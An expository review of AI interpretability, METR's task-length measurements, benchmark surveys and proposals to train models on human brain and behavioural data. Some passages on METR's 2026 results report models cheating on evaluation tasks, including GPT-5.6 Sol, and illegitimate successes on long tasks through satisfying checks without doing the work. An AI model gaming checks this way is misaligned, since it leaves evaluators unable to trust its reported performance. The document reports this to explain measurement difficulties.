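Complete access to a system does not guarantee that we will understand it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried common neuroscience methods on a chip that engineers already understood. They simulated the chip running three early video games and disabled its transistors one at a time. Some transistors were essential for only one game. A neuroscientist might conclude that these transistors were specialised for that game, but they perform simple operations that are not specific to any game. The methods revealed some structure in the chip's activity, but not how the chip processes information.

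Jonas and Kording could recognise the failure because they already knew how the chip worked. Nobody has that answer for a new network, and more than one explanation may pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. The networks computed simple logical functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The researchers found several circuits (smaller parts of a network) that reproduced the behaviour of the whole, several ways to interpret a single circuit, and several algorithms that passed the usual tests by intervention.

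One circuit can have two interpretations. Suppose a unit's output is high only when both of its inputs are high. If high means "true", the unit computes "and". If high means "false", the same unit computes "or", because its output is false only when both inputs are false. Recording or altering the unit cannot show which interpretation is right unless something outside the unit determines what a high signal means.

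This result need not conflict with the finding by He and colleagues that recording a single unit quickly distinguishes two differently wired networks. Their experiment had only two candidates, and the experimenter knew both in advance. Researchers who reverse-engineer a network have to come up with the candidates themselves, so ruling out one explanation may leave many others.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) notes that several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks whose connections are still random. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found activity that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had deliberately left out a correction for testing many places at once. With 10,000 tests and a 5% chance of a false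 alarm in each, we should expect about 500 false alarms. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives.

Explanations can also depend on which examples researchers use. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that using different but equivalent examples, or rewording the prompts, can produce a substantially different circuit for the same behaviour.

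Inspection is still useful, because an intervention can provide good evidence for one step even if it doesn't settle how the rest of the network works. Several circuits might explain the answer "Austin", but any of them would also have to explain why replacing Texas with California inside the network changed the answer to "Sacramento".

### Reading single neurons

Anthropic's tracing method uses features because researchers had come to think that single neurons were too hard to interpret. One neuron in an image-recognition network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so some neurons have to represent several unrelated ones.

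In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that most of the apparent jumble consists of related things. The neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape that both have, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. In the open language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, and about another 7% have two related jobs. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure.

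The new figure depends on what counts as one job. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic but also weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. A researcher who counts only strong responses will conclude that the neuron's one job is to respond to the Titanic, while one who includes the weak ones may conclude that it has several jobs or a broader one. Cammarata acknowledges this and offers the percentage only as a rough guide.

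*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, supports the general point using a different measure, which considers what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron became active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel, and in both cases it made the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact.

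Researchers might then be able to trace circuits through the original neurons, without building a replacement model first. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons can describe a model's computation about as sparsely as one common type of learned feature. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wrote short descriptions of neurons in another model. Using only a description, a second AI model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This does test the descriptions, though comparing against random text makes the test fairly easy.

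Tigges and colleagues also silenced the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity in the parts of the model they studied, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. But even a small share of a model's neurons can leave many to explain. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in error in 23 models and found that larger models need more neurons for each word or piece of a word, though a smaller share of the total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

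A list of what each of 286,000 neurons does would not amount to an algorithm, just as knowing what each transistor does would not explain how Jonas and Kording's chip runs a game. In *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings. Hilton's figure is hard to check because there is no agreed unit for measuring understanding. But it is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because that figure describes the parts individually and not how they work together.

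## Uneven AI performance as evidence of missing functions

Researchers can explain only a little of what happens inside leading AI models, so most arguments about what these models lack start from their mistakes. Mineault and colleagues start from uneven performance, meaning that an AI system excels at some tasks and fails surprisingly at others. They argue that AI improves fastest where training data and tests are plentiful, and stalls where both are scarce.

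Other functions besides metacognition also leave few traces in the data. A flash of insight happens once, and people usually write down only the result. Much social reasoning takes place in conversations that nobody records. Developers might not notice that a model has learned these functions poorly if their tests also leave them out.

If only the tests are missing, developers may be able to close the gap with their usual methods once somebody writes a good test. If the training data are missing too, a new test will reveal the gap but won't give developers the data they need to close it.

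### The chess app

Mineault and colleagues tested three leading models of late 2025: GPT-5.1-Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. They asked each model to write a web app for practising chess, with draggable pieces and three positions in which one move gives checkmate. They ran the request ten times on each model, then checked whether each app worked and whether its positions were legal and solvable.

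None of the models could do this reliably. They wrote hundreds of lines of valid code to display the board and move the pieces, but they often made up impossible positions. In one app, Black was in check on White's turn, which cannot happen in a real game because a player may not end a turn in check.

The researchers also gave repeated feedback to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It kept inventing chess positions, although it could have checked them with chess software the app already used. Mineault and colleagues interpret this as poor metacognition, because the agent did not allow for its own weakness, and poor cognitive flexibility, because it stuck to a failing approach.

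A simpler possibility is that the models could not recognise an illegal position. Researchers could test this by showing a model its own positions and asking whether they are legal. A model that answered correctly would resemble the mice that had learned what the tones meant but licked anyway. If it answered wrongly, its poor grasp of chess would be at least part of the problem, although a programmer who is bad at chess can still use the software.

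These models are now about a year old, and their makers have released much stronger ones. Mineault and colleagues expected that later models might pass this test. They argue more broadly that it is hard to predict where a model will fail. That may be true, but then a perfect chess app would not count against their thesis, so the thesis needs evidence from many more tasks.

### Success on longer tasks

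METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, has collected evidence of this kind. It pays skilled professionals to do software tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports the length of the tasks that each model completes 50% of the time and 80% of the time, measured in human working time. The agents are usually several times faster.

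Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human time, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. If the failure rate is h, the chance of completing a task of length t is e^(−ht). Setting this to 50% and then to 80% gives

t₅₀ = ln 2 / h

t₈₀ = ln 1.25 / h.

The failure rate cancels when we divide one by the other:

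t₈₀ / t₅₀ = ln 1.25 / ln 2 = 0.223 / 0.693 ≈ 0.32.

An agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time should therefore complete 19-minute tasks 80% of the time. A better agent has a lower h, which increases both task lengths but keeps the ratio of the shorter to the longer at 0.32. A ratio below 0.32 suggests that the risk of failure per minute is lower on longer tasks.

Mineault and colleagues found a ratio of about 0.3 for OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, an average of 0.19 for models from GPT-4 onwards, and 0.04 for people. Between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos, the 50% length rose 240-fold, from 4 minutes to 16 hours. They conclude that developers have made each step less prone to error but have hardly changed how errors build up over a long task. They think a large expansion in post-training, the further training a model gets after learning to predict text, lowered the ratio from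 0.3 to 0.2 and restored some of the functions people rely on.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's figures for six recent models as of October 2026. The ratios in the last column are calculated from the two lengths.

| Model | 50% length | 80% length | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 0.10 |
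| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 0.16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 0.18 |

The average ratio is 0.17, which fits the claim that it has stayed near 0.2. Opus 4.6's ratio seems to be partway to the human figure, but it is weak evidence because the model's 50% length could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 61 hours.

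METR does not measure the two lengths separately. For each model, it fits a single curve,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where p is the chance of success, α reflects how capable the model is and β is how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. At 50% the left side is 0, and at 80% it is ln 4. The ratio is therefore 2^(−ln 4/β), which depends only on β.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. On 11 of 12 measures, a model with one β for all systems predicted held-out results better than a model with a separate β for each. Systems with the same β have the same ratio, so this supports Mineault and colleagues' claim that the ratio has not changed since GPT-4. However, it casts some doubt on the earlier drop that they attribute to post-training.

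Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks barely get harder for AI as their length rises from 2 to 30 minutes. A model whose limits lie in that range will have a flatter curve, and so a lower ratio, because of the tasks METR happened to use. This applies to GPT-4, whose 50% length is 4 minutes. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

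### Where the human figure comes from

The human ratio of 0.04 rests on two results from METR's original study. People completed about 50% of 90-minute tasks and about 20% of 16-hour tasks. Mineault and colleagues fitted these with a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to change with length:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/t₅₀)^k).

S is the chance of success. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is below 1. Sixteen hours is 10.7 times as long as 90 minutes, and 20% is 2^(−2.32), so 10.7^k equals 2.32 and k is about 0.36. The ratio is then 0.322^(1/k), or about 0.04.

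This puts people's 80% length at just under 4 minutes, far below both task lengths used to calculate it. The ratio is also sensitive to the share of 16-hour tasks that people completed. It would be 0.02 if they had completed 25% of them and 0.07 if they had completed 15%.

Hamilton (2026) fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data and found a similar k for people, about 0.37, which is some reassurance about the choice of points. The k for leading AI models was 0.6 to 0.9. However, Ord had already pointed out that pooling people of different ability can produce a slow decline even if each person has a constant failure rate.

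Suppose half the testers have a 50% chance of completing a 25-minute task, and the other half have a 50% chance of completing a 12-hour task. Each tester's chance of failing per minute of work is constant, however long the task is. Together, the testers would complete 50% of 90-minute tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks, matching both of the human results. But they would complete 80% of tasks only at a length of about 17 minutes, which is 0.19 times their 50% length. That ratio is the same as the average for AI models since GPT-4.

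These two groups are invented, and real testers probably differ more gradually. Still, the two human results are compatible with either a large gap between people and AI or no gap at all. To find out which is true, METR would need to give each person many tasks of different lengths and estimate each person's curve separately.

METR already fits a separate curve to each AI model, but tasks differ in difficulty as well as length. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Much of its failure rate therefore reflects which tasks it was given rather than slips that could happen in any task.

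METR's data also show only whether an agent succeeded at a task, not when it went wrong. Hamilton infers a falling failure rate by comparing short tasks with long ones, but the same pattern would appear if agents never recovered from a mistake and the long tasks were easier per minute. Hamilton warns that the data are limited, and METR's curve fits them about as well as the Weibull curve does.

Hamilton's analysis nevertheless persuaded Ord to give up the constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord still sees an important gap between people and AI, but adds that a lower k is not clearly better. Suppose two workers each complete 10-hour tasks half the time. The first completes two-hour tasks 80% of the time (a ratio of 0.2), while the second, who has the lower k, reaches 80% only on tasks of 24 minutes or less (a ratio of 0.04). On 100-hour tasks,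 the Weibull formula gives the first a 3% chance of success and the second 21%. The second worker may be better at recovering from mistakes, but is also more likely to fail at something simple.

### Longer tasks in 2026

METR's results have become harder to interpret as models improve. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. In March 2026, METR reported that correcting one mistake in its analysis lowered recent models' 50% lengths by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models.

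In June, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same way. METR's estimate of the task length at which the model succeeds half the time was about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considers none of these figures reliable.

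METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes these capabilities as increasingly hard to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

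Mineault and colleagues warned that AI might remain untrustworthy on long tasks unless the task length it completes 80% of the time rose relative to the length it completes 50% of the time. Both lengths can still grow together while this ratio stays low. If the 80% length stays at a fifth of the 50% length, a model that completes five-week tasks half the time will complete one-week tasks 80% of the time. The ratio matters more to someone who needs 99% reliability. But at that level, Ord notes, the Weibull curve gives a task length only one-twentieth of that from METR's curve, and we cannot tell from the data which is right.

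### Sorting the benchmarks

Mineault and colleagues also examined how companies test their own models. They collected the benchmarks, or standard tests, that appeared in the launch documents for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 37 in all. They then sorted them using a taxonomy from earlier work on AI agents:

| Tier | Progress in AI | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High capability | Language comprehension, face recognition |
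| 2 | Partial progress | Planning, logical reasoning, working memory |
| 3 | Rarely explored | Cognitive flexibility, emotional intelligence, lifelong learning |

GPT-5.2 listed the functions each benchmark was designed to measure, and the researchers assigned the benchmark to the highest tier on that list. Nearly all the benchmarks ended up in tier 2. The two clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2, which requires a model to work out and apply unfamiliar rules, and τ²-bench, which tests how well a model cooperates with people who need customer support.

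The finding is partly circular. Tier 3 consists of functions that AI researchers have rarely explored, and building a benchmark for a function is one way to explore it. If researchers had built many tests of emotional intelligence, it would probably have been in tier 2. The survey still adds some information, since the companies could have chosen the few tier 3 tests that existed. But it cannot show that AI is bad at these functions, because tier 3 is defined by how little researchers have explored them, not by how well models perform.

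The tiers also match cognitive dark matter only loosely. Tier 3 includes touch and the regulation of bodily functions, which nobody would expect a language model's launch document to cover. Abductive reasoning, one of Mineault and colleagues' six functions, is not in the taxonomy, so a test of it would have to be classed under another function, such as logical reasoning.

The researchers repeated the sorting 50 times to check it. This tests whether GPT-5.2 was consistent, but it would not reveal a benchmark that the model misclassified in the same way every time. Having several people sort the same 37 benchmarks without knowing the hypothesis would be a better check, and would take little time. The rule of using the highest tier did, however, work against the paper's conclusion, because a benchmark needed only one tier 3 function to count as an exception.

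A benchmark can also require a function that its designers did not set out to test. For example, an agent that spends hours debugging a program in a coding benchmark has to track whether its fixes are working, which is task monitoring. The survey may therefore underestimate how much companies already reward metacognition.

### What AI could do by late 2026

Abductive reasoning was on the list because AI supposedly needed it to make new discoveries. Mineault and colleagues described it as the key to AI systems "transcending the information in their training data". By December 2026, AI systems had done that in mathematics by solving famous open problems. Defenders of the list could fairly reply that mathematicians had already posed these problems and that a proof is deduction, whereas abduction means coming up with an explanation that nobody had thought to look for. But finding a proof of a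 famous problem often takes an idea that nobody has had before.

There has been progress on tier 3 functions too. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes tests in which the model had to answer without writing out its reasoning. Astra did much better than earlier models on ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and Sally-Anne tasks. In the classic children's test that Sally-Anne tasks are based on, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, because Sally does not know that the marble has moved. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the paper's tests, compared with four for GPT-5.5.

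A short story about a marble is a narrow test of social reasoning, and many versions have been published, so doing well on it does not show that a model can tell when a customer is too embarrassed to ask a question. ARC-AGI-2 is better evidence because its designers invented rules that models would not have seen. It was also one of the few tier 3 tests that companies were already using. Rapid progress on it suggests that the lack of a test may sometimes be a bigger obstacle than the lack of data on human thought.

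The evidence on metacognition is more mixed, because current models differ widely in how often they guess. These results provide little evidence about lifelong learning. An agent that works on one project for a week can reread its notes, and may finish the project without learning anything it will use on the next one.

Performance also remains uneven. In one of METR's new tasks, models had to design tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

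OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines where coding agents help its own researchers and where they still fall short. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks to do with inference, the running of a trained model. This does not fit the idea of cognitive dark matter very well. Code is among the most plentiful training data there is, while watching over a training run sounds more like the monitoring that models are supposed to lack. (It may be easier than it sounds, of course, if the usual signs of trouble are well known.)

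Tidy benchmarks may also overstate AI performance. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated lengths are 33 times what OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times what Google found. METR likewise says that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check.

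### Learning from results that a computer can check

Reinforcement learning may explain both the progress and the remaining gaps. In this training, a model attempts many tasks, and whatever led to success is strengthened. A computer can check whether a program runs or an answer is right, so developers can do this on a huge scale without recording how a person would solve the problem. An agent that checks its work will succeed more often, so training could produce the habit of checking even if nobody gave the model an example of it.

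Mineault and colleagues partly accept this, but disagree about how much post-training can achieve. They say it has recovered some of the functions people use on long tasks, and that reinforcement learning has improved deductive reasoning.

The two explanations predict different weaknesses in AI. A lack of traces in the data would make AI struggle wherever people's thinking goes unrecorded, whether or not a computer can check the outcome. A lack of checkable results would instead make it struggle wherever success is a matter of opinion or takes years to establish, however much people have written about it.

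Three cases favour the explanation based on checkable results. Published proofs leave out most of the false starts and sudden ideas behind them, but a computer can check a proof, and AI has made great progress in mathematics. Philosophers have published an enormous amount of criticism of one another's arguments, but no computer can check who is right, and AI is still worse than people at judging those arguments. AI has also made progress on ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles have definite answers.

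Difficulty in checking answers does not explain OpenAI's trouble with inference code, at least if a computer can readily test whether such code works. Mineault and colleagues could also say that philosophers publish their verdicts but not the thinking that led to them, so good philosophical judgement is missing from the data too. Without an independent measure of how much of a function the data contain, it is too easy to decide afterwards that any weakness is due to cognitive dark matter.

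Rewarding results may also teach a model to satisfy the check without doing the task, as the cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates. According to Metavert, a METR report from May 2026 found that at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. Researchers therefore cannot rely on the check that training rewarded to tell whether a model has acquired metacognition. Reinforcement learning is also hard to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good. Records of how experienced researchers make such choices could be more useful there than in mathematics.

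### Ability profiles

Better tests of behaviour might reveal missing functions without brain recordings. Psychologists have long used item-response theory to estimate people's abilities and the difficulty of questions together, from who answered what correctly. METR's method is a version of this with one ability and one scale of difficulty. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou et al., *Nature*, 2026) instead infers a profile of several abilities from a model's performance.

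A simplified example shows why a profile can be more informative than a single score. Suppose a task makes demands on two abilities, calculation and keeping track of what other people believe. If a model has ability a and the task demands level d, the chance that the model copes with that part is

1 / (1 + e^(d − a)),

and it has to cope with both parts. Take a model with an ability of 5 in calculation and 2 in tracking beliefs. A task that demands 4 in calculation and 1 in tracking beliefs gives it a 73% chance on each part, or 53% overall. If we swap the demands, it has a 98% chance on the calculation but only 12% on the beliefs, or 12% overall. The two tasks have the same average difficulty, so a single score could not predict the difference.

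To estimate such a profile, researchers need tasks that vary one demand without varying the others. METR did not design its tasks to do this. Hamilton points out that length and difficulty are almost inseparable in the data, so the survival curves cannot show whether agents fail on long tasks because there are more steps or because the steps are harder. A test of recovery from mistakes could use a long series of equally easy steps, with an error planted partway through for the person or agent to find. This would measure task monitoring far more directly than a ratio of 0.2 or 0.04 can.

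Researchers also need a list of abilities to test. Google DeepMind proposed a cognitive taxonomy in 2026. A taxonomy based on what people can do, rather than on how much attention AI researchers have given each function, would avoid the circularity in the survey of 37 benchmarks.

A model's performance profile does not show how it works, because two models with the same profile could work quite differently from each other and from a person. Mineault and colleagues want AI to have human-like mental processes partly so that people can anticipate its failures, but they also acknowledge notable progress in building systems that predict when an AI model will succeed. If those predictions become good enough, people may be able to anticipate a model's failures even if it does not think like them.

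## Training AI on records of human thought and brain activity

Mineault and colleagues hope to reduce AI models' failures by training the models on evidence of how people think, in addition to the text people produce. They want developers to use three kinds of data: hidden variables estimated by cognitive models, process data, and brain recordings paired with behaviour.

A cognitive model is a mathematical description of how people do a task. Researchers can fit one to a chess player's moves to estimate things the moves do not show directly, such as how far ahead the player was looking. They can then use the fitted model to generate artificial data that include these estimates, and train an AI system on those data. This approach has a precedent in the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who described problem-solving as a search through a tree of possibilities and identified the rules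 of thumb that keep the search short. AI researchers have since applied the idea successfully.

This approach needs a lot of behavioural data but no new kind of measurement. However, its estimates are only as good as the cognitive model. When simulated planners misunderstood the two-step task, the standard analysis classed them as partly habitual, although they had no habits. An AI system trained on such estimates would learn habits that were absent from the planners.

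Process data include eye and mouse movements, which can reveal the options a person is considering, and think-aloud reports, in which people describe what they are doing as they work on a problem. Brain recordings come from scanners or from electrodes implanted in some patients to monitor epilepsy. Researchers record behaviour at the same time so they can match brain activity to the move or answer that followed.

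Mineault and colleagues suggest collecting all of this from people playing the same games, such as chess, the negotiation game Diplomacy, or the navigation game Sea Hero Quest. A developer could then train one model on the moves alone and another on the moves and the spoken thoughts, and see how much the thoughts add.

### Telling two strategies apart

Suppose someone is choosing between two flats using a table of rent, size, commute and noise level, with a column for each flat. An "adder" works out a total score for one flat, then the other, and picks the one with the higher score. A "comparer" compares the flats one feature at a time and picks the one that is better on more features.

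The two strategies usually lead to the same flat. Suppose someone who adds has a 90% chance of choosing flat A, and someone who compares has an 80% chance. If we thought the strategies equally likely beforehand, a choice of A makes the odds only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125 to 1, in favour of adding.

An eye tracker gives much better evidence. Suppose 80% of an adder's eye movements go to another feature of the same flat, compared with 30% of a comparer's. If the tracker records three movements within the same flat and one to the other flat, then

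odds = (0.9/0.8) × (0.8/0.3)³ × (0.2/0.7) ≈ 6.1.

The person is now about six times as likely to be an adder as a comparer. If they really are an adder, it would take about 50 choices like this one, on average, to reach the same odds without an eye tracker. If the two strategies always led to the same flat, no number of choices would be enough. (The percentages are invented, and the calculation treats each eye movement as independent.)

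In a real study, researchers would have to estimate the 80% and 30%, perhaps by telling some people to add and others to compare. They would then have to assume that people behave the same way without instructions. Some adders might read across the rows to take in the whole table and then add up the scores in their heads. If many did this, the two percentages would be close together and eye movements would hardly help to tell adders from comparers.

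### The brain recordings that already exist

Mineault and colleagues surveyed 21 intensive brain-imaging datasets, which contain many hours of scans from each participant. They sorted the tasks into the three tiers they had used for AI benchmarks and found that the datasets mostly covered vision and language, which AI already handles well. For comparison, they sorted an existing collection of brain-imaging studies and about 12,000 preprints in neuroscience and psychology from 2025. Many of these covered tier 2 functions and some covered tier 3 functions, but typically in short experiments that tested a single hypothesis.

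The tiers cause less trouble here than in the survey of benchmarks, because how much AI researchers have explored a function is a separate question from how much neuroscientists have recorded it. But the comparison is rough, because it sets the tasks in the datasets against the main topic that a language model assigned to each paper. The imbalance may also have a practical cause that more money would not remove, since volunteers can look at photographs in a scanner for hours but cannot have sudden insights repeatedly on demand.

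The proposed first target of about 500 hours of recordings is based on experience with three large neuroscience datasets, one from people looking at photographs and two from mice. Mineault and colleagues say these datasets indicate that 500 hours of well-labelled, accessible data are enough for other neuroscientists to reuse them widely. Wide reuse is a sensible goal for neuroscience, but it is not evidence that 500 hours would improve an AI model. The researchers acknowledge that there are no scaling laws (formulas that predict how much a model will improve with more data) for brain data.

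*How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?* (Lewis, 2026) derives scaling laws for a simple linear model in which both the brain recordings and the task answers contain random noise. The laws give an exchange rate between brain data and ordinary labelled examples, which depends on how noisy each is and how closely the brain activity relates to the task. For instance, if an hour of scanning were worth 1,000 labelled examples but cost as much as 5,000, a developer would do better to buy the examples. Large AI models are much more complicated than Lewis's, so their exchange rates could be quite different.

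### Learning from the odd one out

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the most encouraging results, which required no brain scans. It used 4.7 million judgements from 12,340 people, who saw three pictures at a time and picked the odd one out.

A vision model represents each picture as a list of numbers, from which researchers can calculate the similarity S of any two pictures. The probability that the model treats pictures i and j as the closest pair, leaving k as the odd one out, is

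exp(Sᵢⱼ) / (exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)).

One model represented lizards as similar to certain plants because they shared colours, textures or backgrounds. Suppose the similarity S is 2 for a lizard and a leaf, 1 for the lizard and a dog, and 0 for the leaf and the dog. The model then has a 67% chance of picking the dog as the odd one out, whereas most people would presumably pick the leaf.

The researchers first adjusted one model, the teacher, to match people's choices and to be uncertain where people were likely to disagree. They then trained other vision models on the teacher's judgements of 10 million new sets of three pictures. When the pictures came from very different categories, these models agreed with people between 66% and 69% of the time after this training, compared with between 36% and 57% before.

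They also became better at other tasks. When they had only one labelled example of each category to learn from, their accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. Their accuracy also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of photographs that AI models tend to get wrong.

Mineault and colleagues cite this work under process data, but picking the odd one out records only a person's answer, not how they reached it. The method is closer to their proposal for cognitive models, since the researchers fitted a model to behaviour and used it to generate training data. After training, the models' uncertainty about very different pictures correlated at about 0.5 with how long people took to decide, up from less than 0.2, even though the models had learned only from people's choices. This suggests that the right kind of behavioural data can supply much of what ordinary labels leave out.

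Muttenthaler and colleagues add that human judgement is full of flaws and contradictions, so a perfect match with people may not be desirable. Records of thought have the same problem. People are often overconfident, for example, and a model that learned metacognition from these records could become overconfident too.

### Brain-tuning speech models

Brain-tuning means training an AI model further so that its internal activity predicts recorded brain activity. Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, used recordings of eight people who each listened to 6.4 hours of stories in a scanner. A speech model processes 16 seconds of a story, and an added layer turns the average of its outputs into a prediction for each of 30,000 to 50,000 small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. If **y** is the recorded activity and **ŷ**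 the prediction, training reduces the squared error

‖**ŷ** − **y**‖²

by adjusting both the added layer and the speech model itself. The researchers then test whether the speech model has improved at anything else.

The researchers brain-tuned three kinds of speech model, with a separate copy for each participant. In two of the three, the match with brain regions that process meaning improved by 30%. All three improved on tests such as recognising words and working out what a speaker was asking for. The exception was recognising emotion, where one improved slightly and two got slightly worse.

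Any additional training might have helped, so Moussa and colleagues also trained copies of the models on other things:

| Further training | Result on the tests |
|---|---|
| Predicting the matching brain recordings | Better than the original model on nearly all |
| Predicting recordings from the wrong parts of the stories | Generally worse than the original |
| More practice on the stories' audio, without brain data | About the same as the original |
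| Predicting the activity of a larger speech model | Same as the original or better, but generally worse than brain-tuning |
| Predicting the activity of Llama 2, a text model | Slightly better than brain-tuning on two tests |

The second and third rows are good evidence that the brain recordings contributed something, but the last row suggests that a text model, which is far cheaper than a scanner, can contribute much the same thing. Llama 2 did best on the two tests where brain-tuning helped most. One involved identifying the speech sounds in a clip, and the other involved identifying which of three types of sentence the clip came from. These seem odd tests of meaning, but Moussa and colleagues treat them as such because training on a text model improved performance on them.

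*BrainWavLM* (Vattikonda, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison using 18 to 20 hours of recordings from each of three people. Brain-tuning made a speech model 12.5% better at predicting brain activity, while training it on the activity of the text model LLaMA made it 11.1% better. The two versions did not differ on a test of how well they represented the meanings of words. A model tuned on one person's brain also predicted the other people's brain activity at least 7% better than the original model did. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) found that tuning on brain scans also improved predictions of a faster kind of recording, made with electrodes on the surface of the brain.

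These experiments show that brain-tuning can work, but they don't yet support the argument about cognitive dark matter. The speech models lacked knowledge of word meanings, which is plentiful in text. Mineault and colleagues expect brain data to be most valuable for functions that text captures poorly, so the best test would be whether brain-tuning improves one of those functions.

The gains may also not hold in larger models. Most of the speech models had about 90 million parameters, and Moussa and colleagues found that the benefit shrank as models grew if the amount of brain data stayed the same. Larger models may need more brain data, or they may already have learned most of what they could learn from it.

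### Sarcasm, language and reasoning

*The One Where They Brain-Tune for Social Cognition* (Policzer, Braunstein and Toneva, 2025) came closer to the functions on Mineault and colleagues' list. Six people watched the sitcom *Friends* in a scanner. The researchers trained an audio and video model to predict activity in the superior temporal sulcus, a brain region involved in understanding social interactions. They trained each copy of the model on about 28 hours of one person's recordings.

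The brain-tuned models became significantly better at detecting sarcasm in sitcoms, even after the researchers removed all the clips from *Friends*. They also did better than a model trained on the same episodes without brain data. But they did not improve at judging emotions and sentiment in videos of people talking to a camera, so Policzer and colleagues conclude that the benefit did not extend to a very different setting. The researchers did not include a control with mismatched recordings, which would have helped show that the social content of the brain activity mattered.

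Noise was also a problem. The researchers wanted to use only voxels that met the reliability standard from earlier work, but this would have left some participants with none in the target region. They had to lower the standard, and some participants still had only about 100 usable voxels. A larger dataset might help, but the signal may be weak for some functions.

In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) tried the reverse of brain-tuning on text models. They made the models' activity worse at predicting brain scans while preserving the models' ability to predict words. Other copies went through the same procedure with the scans in the wrong order, which left their match with the brain intact. Across more than 200 language datasets, the models with the weaker match generally performed worse.

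Merlin and Toneva conclude that matching brain activity is important for a model's language ability. A simpler explanation is that brain activity during reading depends on what the words mean, so a model that discards whatever predicts the scans also discards some of the meaning. The comparison models had much less to discard because their scans were in the wrong order.

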